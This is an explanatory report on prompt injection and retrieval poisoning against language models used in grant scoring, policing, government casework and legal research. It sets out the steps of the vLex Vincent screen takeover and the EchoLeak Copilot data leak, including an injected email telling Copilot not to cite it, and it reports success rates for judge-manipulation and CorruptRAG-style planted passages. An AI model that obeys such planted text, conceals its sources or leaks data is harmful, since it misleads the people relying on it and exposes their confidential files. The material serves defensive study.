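A second check can make the number of alarms manageable. If it removed 95 per cent of the 200 false alarms and kept all nine real ones, staff would have 19 to review, and nearly half would be real. They could then read each flagged passage in context and ask the party about it before acting. The tenth attack would still reach the model without an alarm, so the court also has to limit what the model can do if it follows the injected instruction.

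## Grant applications and police case files read by language models

When a funding agency uses a language model to score proposals, each applicant writes the text that produces the score. An injected instruction may only have to raise that number to change the outcome, and an inflated score looks the same as a legitimate one. In a contract review, by contrast, the instruction has to distort an answer that a lawyer will read. In policing, a suspect or a witness may write the text, and prosecutors and judges may later rely on the model's summary of it.

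### AI in grant decisions

CRANE is a research network supported by UK Research and Innovation, a national funding body. It used AI to reject half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After academics objected to the lack of human review, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, as reported on 5 October in Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). No injection is known to have occurred in the call, but the cybersecurity researchers who applied would have needed to fool only the AI to pass the first cut.

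Other funders forbid this use. The European Research Council bars its reviewers from using AI, even a model on their own computer, to assess a proposal or to summarise it so that they can avoid reading it in full (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). The Dutch funder NWO also bans generative AI in reviews, yet it now forbids applicants to hide prompts in their text. An NWO spokesperson said it could not rule out that an outside reviewer would use AI anyway, according to Punt's *NWO verbiedt geheime AI-opdrachten bij subsidieaanvraag* (2026).

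NWO has good reason to worry, because models in everyday use still follow hidden text in documents they are assessing. *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (The Scientist, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid prompts in all submitted papers and caught hundreds of reviewers misusing language models. The number caught does not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model that ignored the prompt. A model might also be more likely to resist an instruction to raise a score than a harmless one, such as the instruction to use certain stock phrases in the organisers' prompts at NeurIPS, another conference. One reviewer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt, a mistake that could cost a grant applicant their funding.

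### A proposed system for auditing AI scores

The Estonian Research Council plans to test AI evaluation of funding applications. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Mari Moora of the University of Tartu asks how an applicant could meaningfully challenge a decision that AI had influenced. She also warns that researchers may start writing applications to suit the algorithm. An agency can discourage this by keeping its model and scoring criteria secret, but that makes its decisions harder to challenge.

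Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a way to reconcile the two aims. The system would work as follows:

1. The agency computes a hash of the uploaded file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. Software reads every layer of the file, including metadata, comments and revision history. It then produces a standard version containing only the readable text and section structure, and computes a hash of that too.
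3. A screening program removes invisible control characters. It also looks for phrases that resemble commands, instructions in the metadata, and large amounts of blank space that may conceal white text. It records what it finds in a report that becomes part of the assessment.
4. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor signs a fingerprint of the model, program, scoring criteria and prompt template. An outside verifier compares this with a list of approved fingerprints that the agency committed to in advance.
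5. The protected program combines the agency's instructions, the criteria, a separator and the standard version of the application. The model produces scores and reasons, and the program signs them together with the hashes and a timestamp.
6. The agency stores this signed bundle in a log that reveals later changes. A human panel receives the bundle with the original application and makes the decision.

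An appeal body could then confirm, without seeing the model itself, that the agency had assessed the right file with the approved model and criteria, and that nobody had altered the scores afterwards. Bicakci stresses that this does not prove the scores were fair or correct.

The paper presents a design and a security analysis. It reports no working implementation, no test against injections and no measurement of the extra computation required.

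Steps 1 to 3 take place outside the protected environment, so the processor's signature does not cover the conversion or the screening. To check them, an auditor would have to repeat the conversion on the original file and compare the hashes. That requires the conversion software, and if the agency publishes it, applicants can use it to test ways of hiding instructions until they find one that survives the conversion.

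Visible instructions may also get through the screening, because it looks for wording such as "assign maximum score", which an attacker can rephrase. An honest proposal to study prompt injection would also contain such wording. Bicakci describes detected attempts as a "scored" attribute of the evaluation but does not explain how they would affect an applicant's result. If a flag lowered the score, the system would penalise researchers who work on AI security.

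The system also does not check facts. Zhang and colleagues found other false material hidden in résumés, including copied job requirements and a professional certification. *ResumeShield* (2026) explains that such material can work more reliably than an instruction because many screening systems sort a résumé into fixed fields before they score it. An invented certificate fits one of those fields. A grant applicant could invent a publication in the same way, and the agency would have to check outside records to find out.

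### Success rates of attacks on scoring models

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of language models that evaluate text or other material. Five of the studies on attacks are directly relevant to grant scoring.

Raina and colleagues searched for short phrases that raise the score of any text they are added to. Shi and colleagues built JudgeDeceiver, a program that optimises an injected passage until a model chooses the attacker's text over competing texts. Maloyan and Namiot compared four kinds of injection, and Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that a punctuation mark or an opening such as "Solution" could get an empty answer marked as correct.

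| Study | Year | What the model did | Models attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | 2024 | Scored or compared texts | GPT-3.5 and small open models | Up to about 70% |
| Shi and colleagues | 2024 | Chose the best answer | Four open models | 89–99% on average |
| Shi and colleagues | 2024 | Chose the best answer | Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% |
| Shi and colleagues | 2024 | Chose the best answer | GPT-4 | 79% |
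| Maloyan and Namiot | 2025 | Judged text, code and arguments | Open models | 50–68% on average |
| Maloyan and Namiot | 2025 | Judged text, code and arguments | GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 27–44% |
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | Judged translations, code and other work | GPT-4o | About 70% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | Marked answers right or wrong | Several, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 | Up to 80–90% |

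The studies define success differently, so their rates cannot be averaged. They are also old for this field, with no model in the table newer than 2025. An agency that buys a leading commercial model today should expect lower rates.

Confidentiality may lead agencies to use smaller open models that they can run themselves. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) used such models on real applications in a secure environment, and averaged up to ten scores from differently worded prompts. Averaging reduces random variation, but it does not remove the effect of an instruction injected into an application, because the model reads that instruction every time.

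The review also casts doubt on secrecy as a defence, despite Bicakci's claim that an applicant who cannot observe the model cannot systematically exploit it. Raina and colleagues found their phrases on a small open model, and the phrases then worked on larger ones. Shi and colleagues used an open model to prepare their attacks on Claude and GPT-4. An applicant could do the same, and the agency's score reports would show whether the attack had worked.

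Ding and colleagues (2026) made a model's judgments up to 27.9 per cent less accurate in the area they targeted by editing only the scoring criteria. The model still did well on standard tests, and independent raters preferred the altered criteria. If an agency employee slipped such criteria through the approval process, Bicakci's system would certify that the model had used them.

### Scoring each application or comparing pairs

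Raina and colleagues found that absolute scoring, in which the model rates each text by itself, is significantly easier to manipulate than comparison, in which the model judges texts against each other. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, a single phrase meant to work on any text cannot easily meet the competing demands of a comparison. For example, a phrase that makes the model prefer whichever text it reads first backfires when the attacker's text comes second.

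JudgeDeceiver overcomes this by optimising the injected passage to work in any position. The attacker in Shi and colleagues' tests controlled one text and knew nothing about the competing ones, as an applicant would. The best handwritten injection succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, less than half as often as JudgeDeceiver. Comparing applications therefore makes a handwritten injection less likely to work, but offers little protection against an applicant who can run optimisation software.

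Comparison also costs more. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of judgments needed to compare *n* items in both orders with *m* models:

*n* × (*n* − 1) × *m*

For 200 applications and three models, that is 119,400 judgments, against 600 if each model scores every application once. An agency can compare only some of the pairs and estimate the rest of the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, as *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes. The method gives each item a strength, and the chance that A beats B is

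P(A beats B) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are their strengths. If each application met ten others, the three models would make 6,000 judgments.

Under the formula, two equally good proposals each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and an injection that triples the apparent strength of one raises its chance to 75 per cent. If both applicants cheat, they are back at 50 per cent, but each still has a 75 per cent chance against an equally good honest proposal. This is consistent with experiments cited in *ResumeShield*, in which injected self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but stopped working once it became widespread. Proposals close to the funding cut-off are similar in quality almost by definition, so a rare injection helps most there.

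Another drawback of comparison is that a hostile application shares a prompt with a rival's, so its injected text could claim that the rival's project is ineligible. With 200 applications, each one appears in only 1 per cent of the possible pairs, which limits the harm to any single rival. A prompt that ranked all 200 at once would not have this limit.

The quality of the judgments matters too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), absolute scoring gave 67 per cent of pairs identical scores, and direct comparison recovered differences that the ties had hidden. But models can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes.

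An agency that uses a model would do best to have several unrelated models compare applications in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Maloyan and Namiot used committees of seven different models to cut the success rate of attacks to as little as 10 to 19 per cent. At least one attack in ten still succeeds, so a person should read every application before the agency rejects it. This review is the only protection for an honest applicant whom a cheat pushes below the cut-off.

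*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) weakened real proposals to a British research council in six respects, such as budget and timeline, to test whether models would notice. Researchers could add injections to the weakened copies and measure how often models then rate them above the originals.

### Police summaries and redactions

In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) examine what could happen if police in England and Wales used language models for 15 tasks, including summarising reports, drafting witness statements and redacting documents. Prompt attacks are one of the 17 risks they identify.

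They give two examples, and in both the attacker is a user of the police tool. In the first, the user gets around the tool's fixed prompts and changes its output in a way that later readers do not expect. In the second, the user extracts the list of information that a redaction tool is supposed to black out, then injects an instruction that changes the list. The tool might then leave a protected witness's address visible, or hide a passage that would help the defence.

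An outsider could attempt the same thing indirectly, because police files are full of text written by suspects and witnesses. A message on a seized phone might contain an instruction for any AI summarising the conversation to leave out a payment. The officer would then receive a fluent summary that did not mention it.

The error could then affect decisions throughout the case. The police prepare a case summary before the charging decision, and in more serious cases the Crown Prosecution Service uses the file to decide whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction. If it charges the suspect, defence lawyers read the evidence they receive and advise on a plea. When the defendant pleads guilty, there is no trial at which witnesses could correct the record, and the court may rely on the summary at sentencing. Calder and colleagues cite official figures showing that 73 per cent of cases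 in magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court end in a guilty plea. The same information can later influence which prison the offender is sent to and whether they are granted parole.

Each stage adds a reader, who may not check the original messages. If an officer, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer all checked them, and each independently had an even chance of noticing the missing payment, all three would miss it one time in eight. If only the officer checked, the officer would miss it half the time. The defence also has little reason to point out an omission that helps its client, so the adversarial system is better at catching errors that strengthen the prosecution's case than errors that weaken it.

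All of this is hypothetical, including the path from a false summary to a wrong sentence, and Calder and colleagues report no actual prompt attack on a police tool. The errors they document did not involve an attacker. A trial tool in Hertfordshire added a description of a woman to a witness statement, although nobody had described her in the interview. In the West Midlands, Microsoft Copilot produced incorrect information about a football match, which became part of the intelligence behind a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans in 2025.

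The chief constable wrote that the force had believed the match came from a Google search. A force that cannot say which tool produced a claim would struggle to trace an injection. Hertfordshire's trial required officers to disclose every version of the transcript and statement that the tool produced, which is laborious but may help. Comparing those versions could show where a passage disappeared, provided the force had also kept the original file, the prompts and the tool's version number.

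### Benefits, immigration and records requests

No injection attack on a benefits, immigration or records-request system has been publicly confirmed, and no results from an official test for one have been published. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) says the threat to American state and local government is probably increasing. Exposure is growing as more government employees use generative AI. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 82 per cent of state and territorial chief information officers said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The attacks described in the article are mostly demonstrations on general office and programming software, such as email assistants and document search.

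Published evaluations of casework tools have examined matters other than prompt injection. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether generative AI helps the officials who decide claims. The campaign group Foxglove criticises a British Home Office tool for caseworkers because of its error rate and because many of the caseworkers who tried it did not trust it. A tool could help officials, make few errors and have caseworkers' trust, yet still follow an instruction in a claimant's letter.

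Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can test for this before launching its proposed assistant for benefits caseworkers. The assistant won £50,000 of technical support in May 2026, according to *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (Horton, 2026).

Records requests need the strictest test, because the documents an agency releases may contain text from companies or individuals with an interest in what stays hidden. An injection could make a redaction tool miss a name, and the agency cannot recall the document after publication. It could also make the tool black out too much, and the requester cannot tell that the agency never meant to withhold that text.

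## The fake login screen in the Vincent legal research assistant

An AI assistant's answer can take over the reader's screen if the program that displays it treats part of the answer as code. In December 2025, PromptArmor, a company that looks for security flaws in AI products, disclosed a flaw of this kind in Vincent, the assistant of the legal research platform vLex. The legal software company Clio had bought vLex a month earlier for $1 billion. vLex counted eight of the top ten global law firms among its customers.

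### From a false quotation to a stolen password

In PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, a user finds a study of case law online and uploads it to Vincent. An attacker has added a quotation from an invented witness at the bottom of the document, in white text on a white page. The witness describes setting up a secure login and recites the code he supposedly wrote for it in HTML, the markup language of web pages.

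The user selects the document and asks Vincent to list the direct quotes, one per line. Vincent finds the false quotation among the genuine ones and repeats it, including the code. The user's browser receives the code as part of the vLex page and runs it. The code covers the whole window with a white panel and loads a page from the attacker's server inside it. That page imitates the vLex login screen, and any password the user types there goes to the attacker.

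The fake screen appears inside the real page, so the address bar still shows vLex's address. The usual advice to check it before typing a password would not help.

PromptArmor calls the hidden passage a prompt injection, but the passage contains no instructions for the model. Vincent did what the user asked and quoted the document accurately, so a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions could have produced the same answer. A detector that looks for commands might also fail to flag the quotation, just as most detectors tested on contracts failed to flag false claims that contained no commands. The attack targets the browser. It is a form of cross-site scripting, in which someone gets a website to deliver their code to another user's browser. Web developers were dealing with such attacks long before language models.

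Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, compare Vincent with the Connecticut and Parauapebas cases and consider it by far the most dangerous of the three. They advise lawyers to check documents before the model reads them, because reviewing an answer cannot reveal whose instructions the model followed. This is sound advice for slanted summaries, but it would not have been enough here, because a scan for hidden text would have found the white quotation but missed the same words in black type. They also recommend ranking AI tools by what they can execute rather than by what they can read, which fits this flaw better.

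### What PromptArmor showed and what vLex fixed

PromptArmor demonstrated the whole attack, from the uploaded document to the login details in the attacker's server logs. It also got Vincent's answers to run JavaScript code in the user's browser. One script displayed the user's session cookies, which the browser sends with each request to show that the user has already logged in. Anyone who copies these cookies can often use the account without a password.

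The report also lists leaking data without a click, forcing downloads, mining cryptocurrency and stealing session cookies as possible attacks, but describes no demonstration of them. Cookie theft is the most credible of these, because a script that displays a cookie has already read it and needs only one request to send it to an outside server. vLex stored the chats, so a hostile script could also have run again whenever someone reopened the chat containing it.

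The first version of PromptArmor's report *CaseBreak* had "RCE" in its title, short for remote code execution, which often means that an attacker can run programs on a company's servers. According to the revised version, the findings do not indicate that attackers could do this or that data leaked between customers. The scripts ran in the browser of whoever opened the hostile answer, so they threatened the files that person could see, not those of every vLex customer. That could still be many files if the person was a partner with access to all of a firm's matters.

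PromptArmor mentions no real attack that used the flaw, and no other report of one is known. Someone may still have used it, and evidence that nobody did would require searching the stored chats for hostile code.

PromptArmor told vLex about the flaw privately and also reported others, including unsafe display of formatting that the model generates. It says vLex responded quickly and effectively, making changes in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before publication. PromptArmor does not list the changes, and no account by vLex has come to light, so an outsider cannot tell whether vLex blocked only the code in the demonstration or rebuilt the way Vincent displays every answer.

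PromptArmor advises vLex's customers to label document collections that may contain untrusted files and make them visible only to authorised individuals, so that a hostile document reaches fewer colleagues. It also advises them to prohibit uploads from unverified internet sources. Firms can follow this advice for material they don't need, such as a case-law study by an unknown author, but they still have to read the documents their opponents disclose.

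### How to display an answer safely

Vincent's web page treated the whole answer as vLex's own text, although an attacker had written part of it. A model that reads untrusted content may repeat it, so its output is untrusted too. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend treating all model output as untrusted until it passes a set of fixed checks. These checks can be dependable because a browser, unlike a language model, follows exact rules for telling code from text.

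The simplest defence is to show the answer as plain text. Before the answer reaches the browser, software replaces the characters that begin HTML code with harmless equivalents that look the same on screen. The user would then have seen strange code among the witness quotations, which would also have exposed the attack. But plain text has no headings, tables or links to cases, and legal researchers want these.

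A tool can restore some of these by allowing a short list of formatting elements. Many assistants write in Markdown, a notation in which, for example, asterisks around a word make it bold. The software converts the Markdown into page elements, keeps those on the list, such as headings, bold type and tables, and discards the rest. A list of forbidden elements would be weaker, because an attacker may know one that the programmer forgot. The filter should run after the conversion, when it can examine exactly what the browser will receive. It should also run every time someone opens a chat, not only when the software saves an answer, so that it catches hostile answers saved before the fix.

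The browser can also enforce a content security policy, a set of rules sent with a website's pages that limits where scripts, images and other material may load from. Vincent's fake login page was an embedded object from another site, so a rule against such objects would have left only a blank white panel. The attacker might then have written the login form directly in HTML, so the policy also has to stop forms from sending data to other sites.

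Reddy and Gujral propose a policy that bans embedded objects, frames, forms and all scripts. A modern chat application needs its own scripts, so this ban can apply only to the part of the page that shows the answer. Developers can put the answer in a sandboxed frame, which the browser treats as a separate site with fewer privileges. Code in the frame can't cover the rest of the window or read vLex's cookies, and the browser can block scripts and form submissions there.

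The server can also protect the session cookie with a setting called HttpOnly, which lets the browser send the cookie to vLex but prevents scripts from reading or copying it. The cookies in PromptArmor's demonstration evidently lacked this protection. Even with HttpOnly, a malicious script can still act as the user while the page is open, because the browser attaches the cookie to the script's requests.

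Passwords need a different defence because the user types them in voluntarily. A passkey is a login credential that works only on the site it was created for, so a page on the attacker's server could not use it. The attacker could still use a one-time code by entering it on the real site within seconds.

These measures have to cover every program that displays the answer, including a case-management system that stores it or an email that quotes it. Running the model in-house does not remove the problem. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes the same kind of screen takeover in the desktop app of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The app also had three flaws that could leak data without the user clicking anything. A court that runs its model on its own machines to protect confidential files could still leak them through the app that displays the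 answers.

### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also depended on a program acting on the model's output, but it took data instead of a password. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack worked:

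1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email read as though they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection detector lets them through.
2. The email repeats the instructions under headings about different office topics, such as staff induction and leave. Questions on any of these topics can then lead Copilot to retrieve the email.
3. The employee asks Copilot such a question. Following the email, the model picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into the web address of an image.
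4. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but its filter misses a Markdown form that puts the address on a separate line.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The stolen information is part of the address, so it leaves with the request.

The browser requests the image by sending its address to the attacker's server, which records the address whether or not the image exists. An address of 2,000 characters can hold about 300 words, enough for a client's bank details or the terms of a settlement offer.

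Microsoft's content security policy blocked the last step at first, because it allowed images only from a list of about 30 addresses and address patterns. The researchers looked for a listed service that would pass the request on and found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Microsoft Teams did not require this and would fetch any address it received. The researchers also wrote in the email that its recipient should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source.

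Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, also lists no exploitation. It classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses, which would describe the Vincent flaw equally well.

Researchers carried out EchoLeak as a demonstration, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection weaponised to take data from an AI system in production. The general method was also older. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in the same product, Copilot, in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked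 the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

### Closing the way out

The software developer Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an example of a "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A law firm's assistant can hardly avoid the first two, because it has to read client files alongside documents from the other side, but it can work without a way to send data out.

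To prevent automatic loading from leaking data, a content security policy must restrict images, other media and background connections to the application's own server. Even if the model writes an outside address, the browser will not contact that server to load it. Developers should also leave images off the list of permitted formatting. Reddy and Gujral include plain images in their safe subset, although EchoLeak needed only a plain image.

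Exceptions for trusted sites can reopen the route, as the Teams service did. Willison (2026) describes a similar leak from Superhuman AI, an email assistant whose policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs at the same address and can store data it receives through an image request. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injected instruction in one message made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical messages, to an attacker's form. Superhuman has since issued a fix. Before allowing a site, a developer would have to know that no service on it forwards or stores the data it receives, and that the owner will never add one that does.

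Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed proxy for applications that must show outside images. The application attaches a cryptographic signature and an expiry time to each image address it has approved, and the proxy fetches only addresses with a valid signature. A model cannot forge the signature because it does not have the key. The proxy gives no protection if the application signs addresses written by the model without checking them.

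Links need a separate rule, because a policy on loading images does not stop someone from clicking a link. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links. A legal research tool could keep its links to cases if the model supplied only a case number and ordinary software looked up the address. An assistant that can send email or open web pages by itself can also leak data through those tools, and only restricting the tools can prevent that.

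One of Microsoft's defences is to deterministically block known exfiltration methods (Microsoft, 2025). Cyber Security News gives malicious links and images inserted through HTML as examples. Blocking known methods does not stop new ones, such as the Markdown form in EchoLeak. A policy that blocks every outside source by default does not require defenders to predict which notation an attacker will use.

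Reddy and Gujral rate each defence against each step of EchoLeak. In their table, a strict browser policy and a signed proxy prevent the leak, but labelling outside text and restricting the answer's format do not. They based these ratings on reasoning and ran no experiments. Their reasoning is strongest for the browser policy, which works the same way whatever an attacker gets the model to write.

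With the supplier's permission, a law firm can test its own assistant by placing an image on a server it controls and quoting a Markdown image link to it in a harmless document. The firm then asks the assistant to repeat the quotation and checks the server's log. A request from the user's browser shows that the assistant's output can make the browser contact an outside server. The absence of a request is weaker evidence that it can't, since Copilot removed ordinary image links but still let another form through. The firm can also read the content security policy in its browser's developer tools to see which outside sites the assistant's page may load images from.

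## Planted documents in search indexes and training data

Someone who plants a false document in the retrieval index can make the system misstate the law, even if a strict browser policy stops its answers from leaking files. Most published experiments on this attack use general-knowledge questions, so their success rates do not apply directly to a court or law firm.

### The two conditions for a planted passage

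*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that most later work builds on. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants a passage that must meet two conditions. The search has to return the passage for that question (the retrieval condition), and the model has to give the false answer after reading it, even if true passages are next to it in the prompt (the generation condition).

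The retrieval condition depends on a similarity score, which compares the passage with the question but does not measure whether the passage is true or who wrote it. An attacker who cannot see the index or the search program can still get a high score by copying the question into the passage. Zou and colleagues began each planted passage with the question and followed it with about 30 words of false prose written by GPT-4. They checked that a model reading only that prose gave the false answer, and had GPT-4 try again if it didn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

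The researchers tested the attack on three collections: Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (about 5.2 million), which draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (about 8.8 million), which draws on the web. They planted five passages for each of 100 questions per collection. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded for 97 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, 99 per cent in HotpotQA and 91 per cent in MS-MARCO. The rate was at least 88 per cent across all eight models they tried.

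Cruder attacks show why both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only the question, the search always returned it, but the model gave the false answer just 3 per cent of the time on Natural Questions. When they planted only the false prose, it filled about half of the five search results, and the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, the false prose alone filled nearly all the results, and the attack succeeded every time. An attacker may therefore need only a fluent, relevant page, with nothing unusual in it for a defender to detect.

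The headline rates are weaker evidence about the generation condition because the model seldom had to choose between true and false text. The tool gave it five passages, and on Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of them were planted.

### From five planted passages to one

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage by planting a single passage per question. In their attack, CorruptRAG, the passage repeats the question, attributes the correct answer to outdated sources, and says the latest data confirm the false one. In a second version, a language model rewrites the passage as ordinary encyclopaedic prose.

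The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of each kind of passage when the researchers planted one per question and GPT-4o wrote the answers.

| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52 | 67 | 61 |
| Direct instruction to give the false answer | 67 | 78 | 64 |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 89 | 84 | 85 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85 | 89 | 88 |

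CorruptRAG succeeded between 84 and 98 per cent of the time across the three datasets and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). Each test used 100 questions with short factual answers.

CorruptRAG passages, which call the truth outdated, worked better than direct instructions to the model. A language model used as a detector caught only 10 per cent of these passages, compared with 95 per cent of the direct instructions. Most of the detectors tested on contracts were also weak at detecting false statements that contain no command.

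When the researchers supplied additional correct knowledge on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o mini fell from 69 to 14 per cent, but the rate for CorruptRAG's fixed wording only fell from 97 to 80. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five also made little difference. More disagreement does not count strongly against a passage that has already explained why other sources disagree with it.

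The attack works only if the attacker anticipates the question, and the version with fixed wording fails on related questions that it doesn't name. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may resist better. *Architecture Matters* (2026), which does not test a legal tool, describes a benchmark in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude were markedly more resistant than others.

Other studies since PoisonedRAG have had mixed results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CPA-RAG*, wrote planted passages that sound more natural and do not simply repeat the question, and report that these worked against a commercial service on Alibaba's BaiLian platform. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that 13 attacks worked well on standard datasets but much less well on expanded versions of those datasets.

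One reason may be that real indexes store long documents as separate passages. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks work only when documents are too short to need splitting. If a split falls between the copied question and the false claim, neither passage may meet both conditions. The same paper presents a method for writing planted text that survives this processing, so defenders should not rely on splitting to stop an attack.

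Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, so a reply that mentioned the answer only to reject it would count. When they read the replies themselves, they found similar rates, usually a few points lower. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) separates mentions of a false answer from endorsements, and finds that some defences introduce false answers of their own.

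### A false amendment to a notice period

Zhang and colleagues illustrate CorruptRAG with a passage claiming that, according to the latest data, we are in the 19th century. Few readers would believe that. A false notice that a statute has changed would be more believable, because statutes do change and legal researchers routinely read pages announcing changes.

Suppose that landlords in the invented tribunal's country must give tenants two months' notice of eviction. A letting company publishes an article falsely claiming that an amendment cut the period to 14 days on 1 March and that many guides still give the old figure. The tribunal's index includes legal articles collected from the web. In May, a clerk asks how much notice a landlord had to give, and the tool retrieves the article along with four accurate sources that give the period as two months: a January copy of the statute, a tenants'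 guide and two past decisions.

Four sources against one may look reassuring, but these four cannot refute the article. They all date from before 1 March, so they would say two months whether or not the law had changed afterwards:

P(older source says two months | law later changed) = P(older source says two months | law unchanged)

The older sources therefore do not change the probability of an amendment. The clerk needs the official text of the statute in force on the date of the notice. If the clerk relies on the article instead, the tribunal may accept a 14-day notice as valid, and the tenant could lose their home nearly seven weeks early.

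A developer cannot solve this by training the model to distrust recent sources. A later statute normally overrides an earlier one, so lawyers are right to take reports of an amendment seriously. A tool that ignored every reported change would soon give outdated advice, even without an attack.

Some planted text does not contradict the true sources. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes one attack that adds timestamps and signs of authority, and another that presents the false text as an update compatible with other sources. The letting company could write that the two-month rule still stands but that tenancies signed online now have a 14-day period. A program that searched for contradictions might find none, because the older sources do not mention online tenancies.

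Legal research tools have trouble with dates even without an attack. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that retrieval has changed the typical error of legal AI from inventing citations to citing real documents anachronistically or without the context that gives them legal force. A similarity score does not show that one version of a section replaced another.

The closest published work to an attack on a legal index is *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which concerns building rules. It notes that earlier research treats recency only as an attacker's trick, and says nobody had examined whether these systems, even without an attacker, attribute a figure to the regulation that governs it. In the eviction example, a tool would need to connect "two months" or "14 days" to a particular section and date,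 and the article might include neither.

### How planted text displaces true evidence

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much planted text damages retrieval, before a model reads anything. It examined the top ten results for 623 queries across two small research collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). Each planted document contained the full query followed by other text.

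The table gives their results for SciFact with a hybrid search, which combines word matching with a comparison of meaning. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top.

| Planted documents per query | Ranking score | Queries with a relevant document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.465 | 66.3% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 0.232 | 59.3% |
| 5 | 0.183 | 54.7% |

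A single planted document reached the top ten results for every SciFact query and for 89 per cent of the NFCorpus queries. Five such documents made up about a thousandth of the SciFact collection.

The ranking score fell much faster than the share of queries that still had some true evidence. The usual formula for this score explains why. If a query has one relevant document, the score is

1 ÷ log₂(position + 1)

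which gives 1 for first place and about 0.36 for sixth. Five planted documents at the top can therefore cut the score by nearly two-thirds without pushing the true document off the list. Most of the true evidence in the test evidently moved down rather than out.

If planted text pushes a statute down to sixth place in the search results, the effect depends on how many results the tool passes to the model. With ten results, the model would still receive the statute and have to choose between it and the planted text. If the tool passed on only five, the statute would be left out, much as happened in the PoisonedRAG tests.

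Sung and colleagues also varied how much of the query the attacker knew. For 162 SciFact queries with at least eight significant words, they planted five documents that each contained a few of those words, chosen at random. With two words, about a fifth of the query, a planted document reached the top ten 39.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 89.5 per cent with four words and 100 per cent with the full query.

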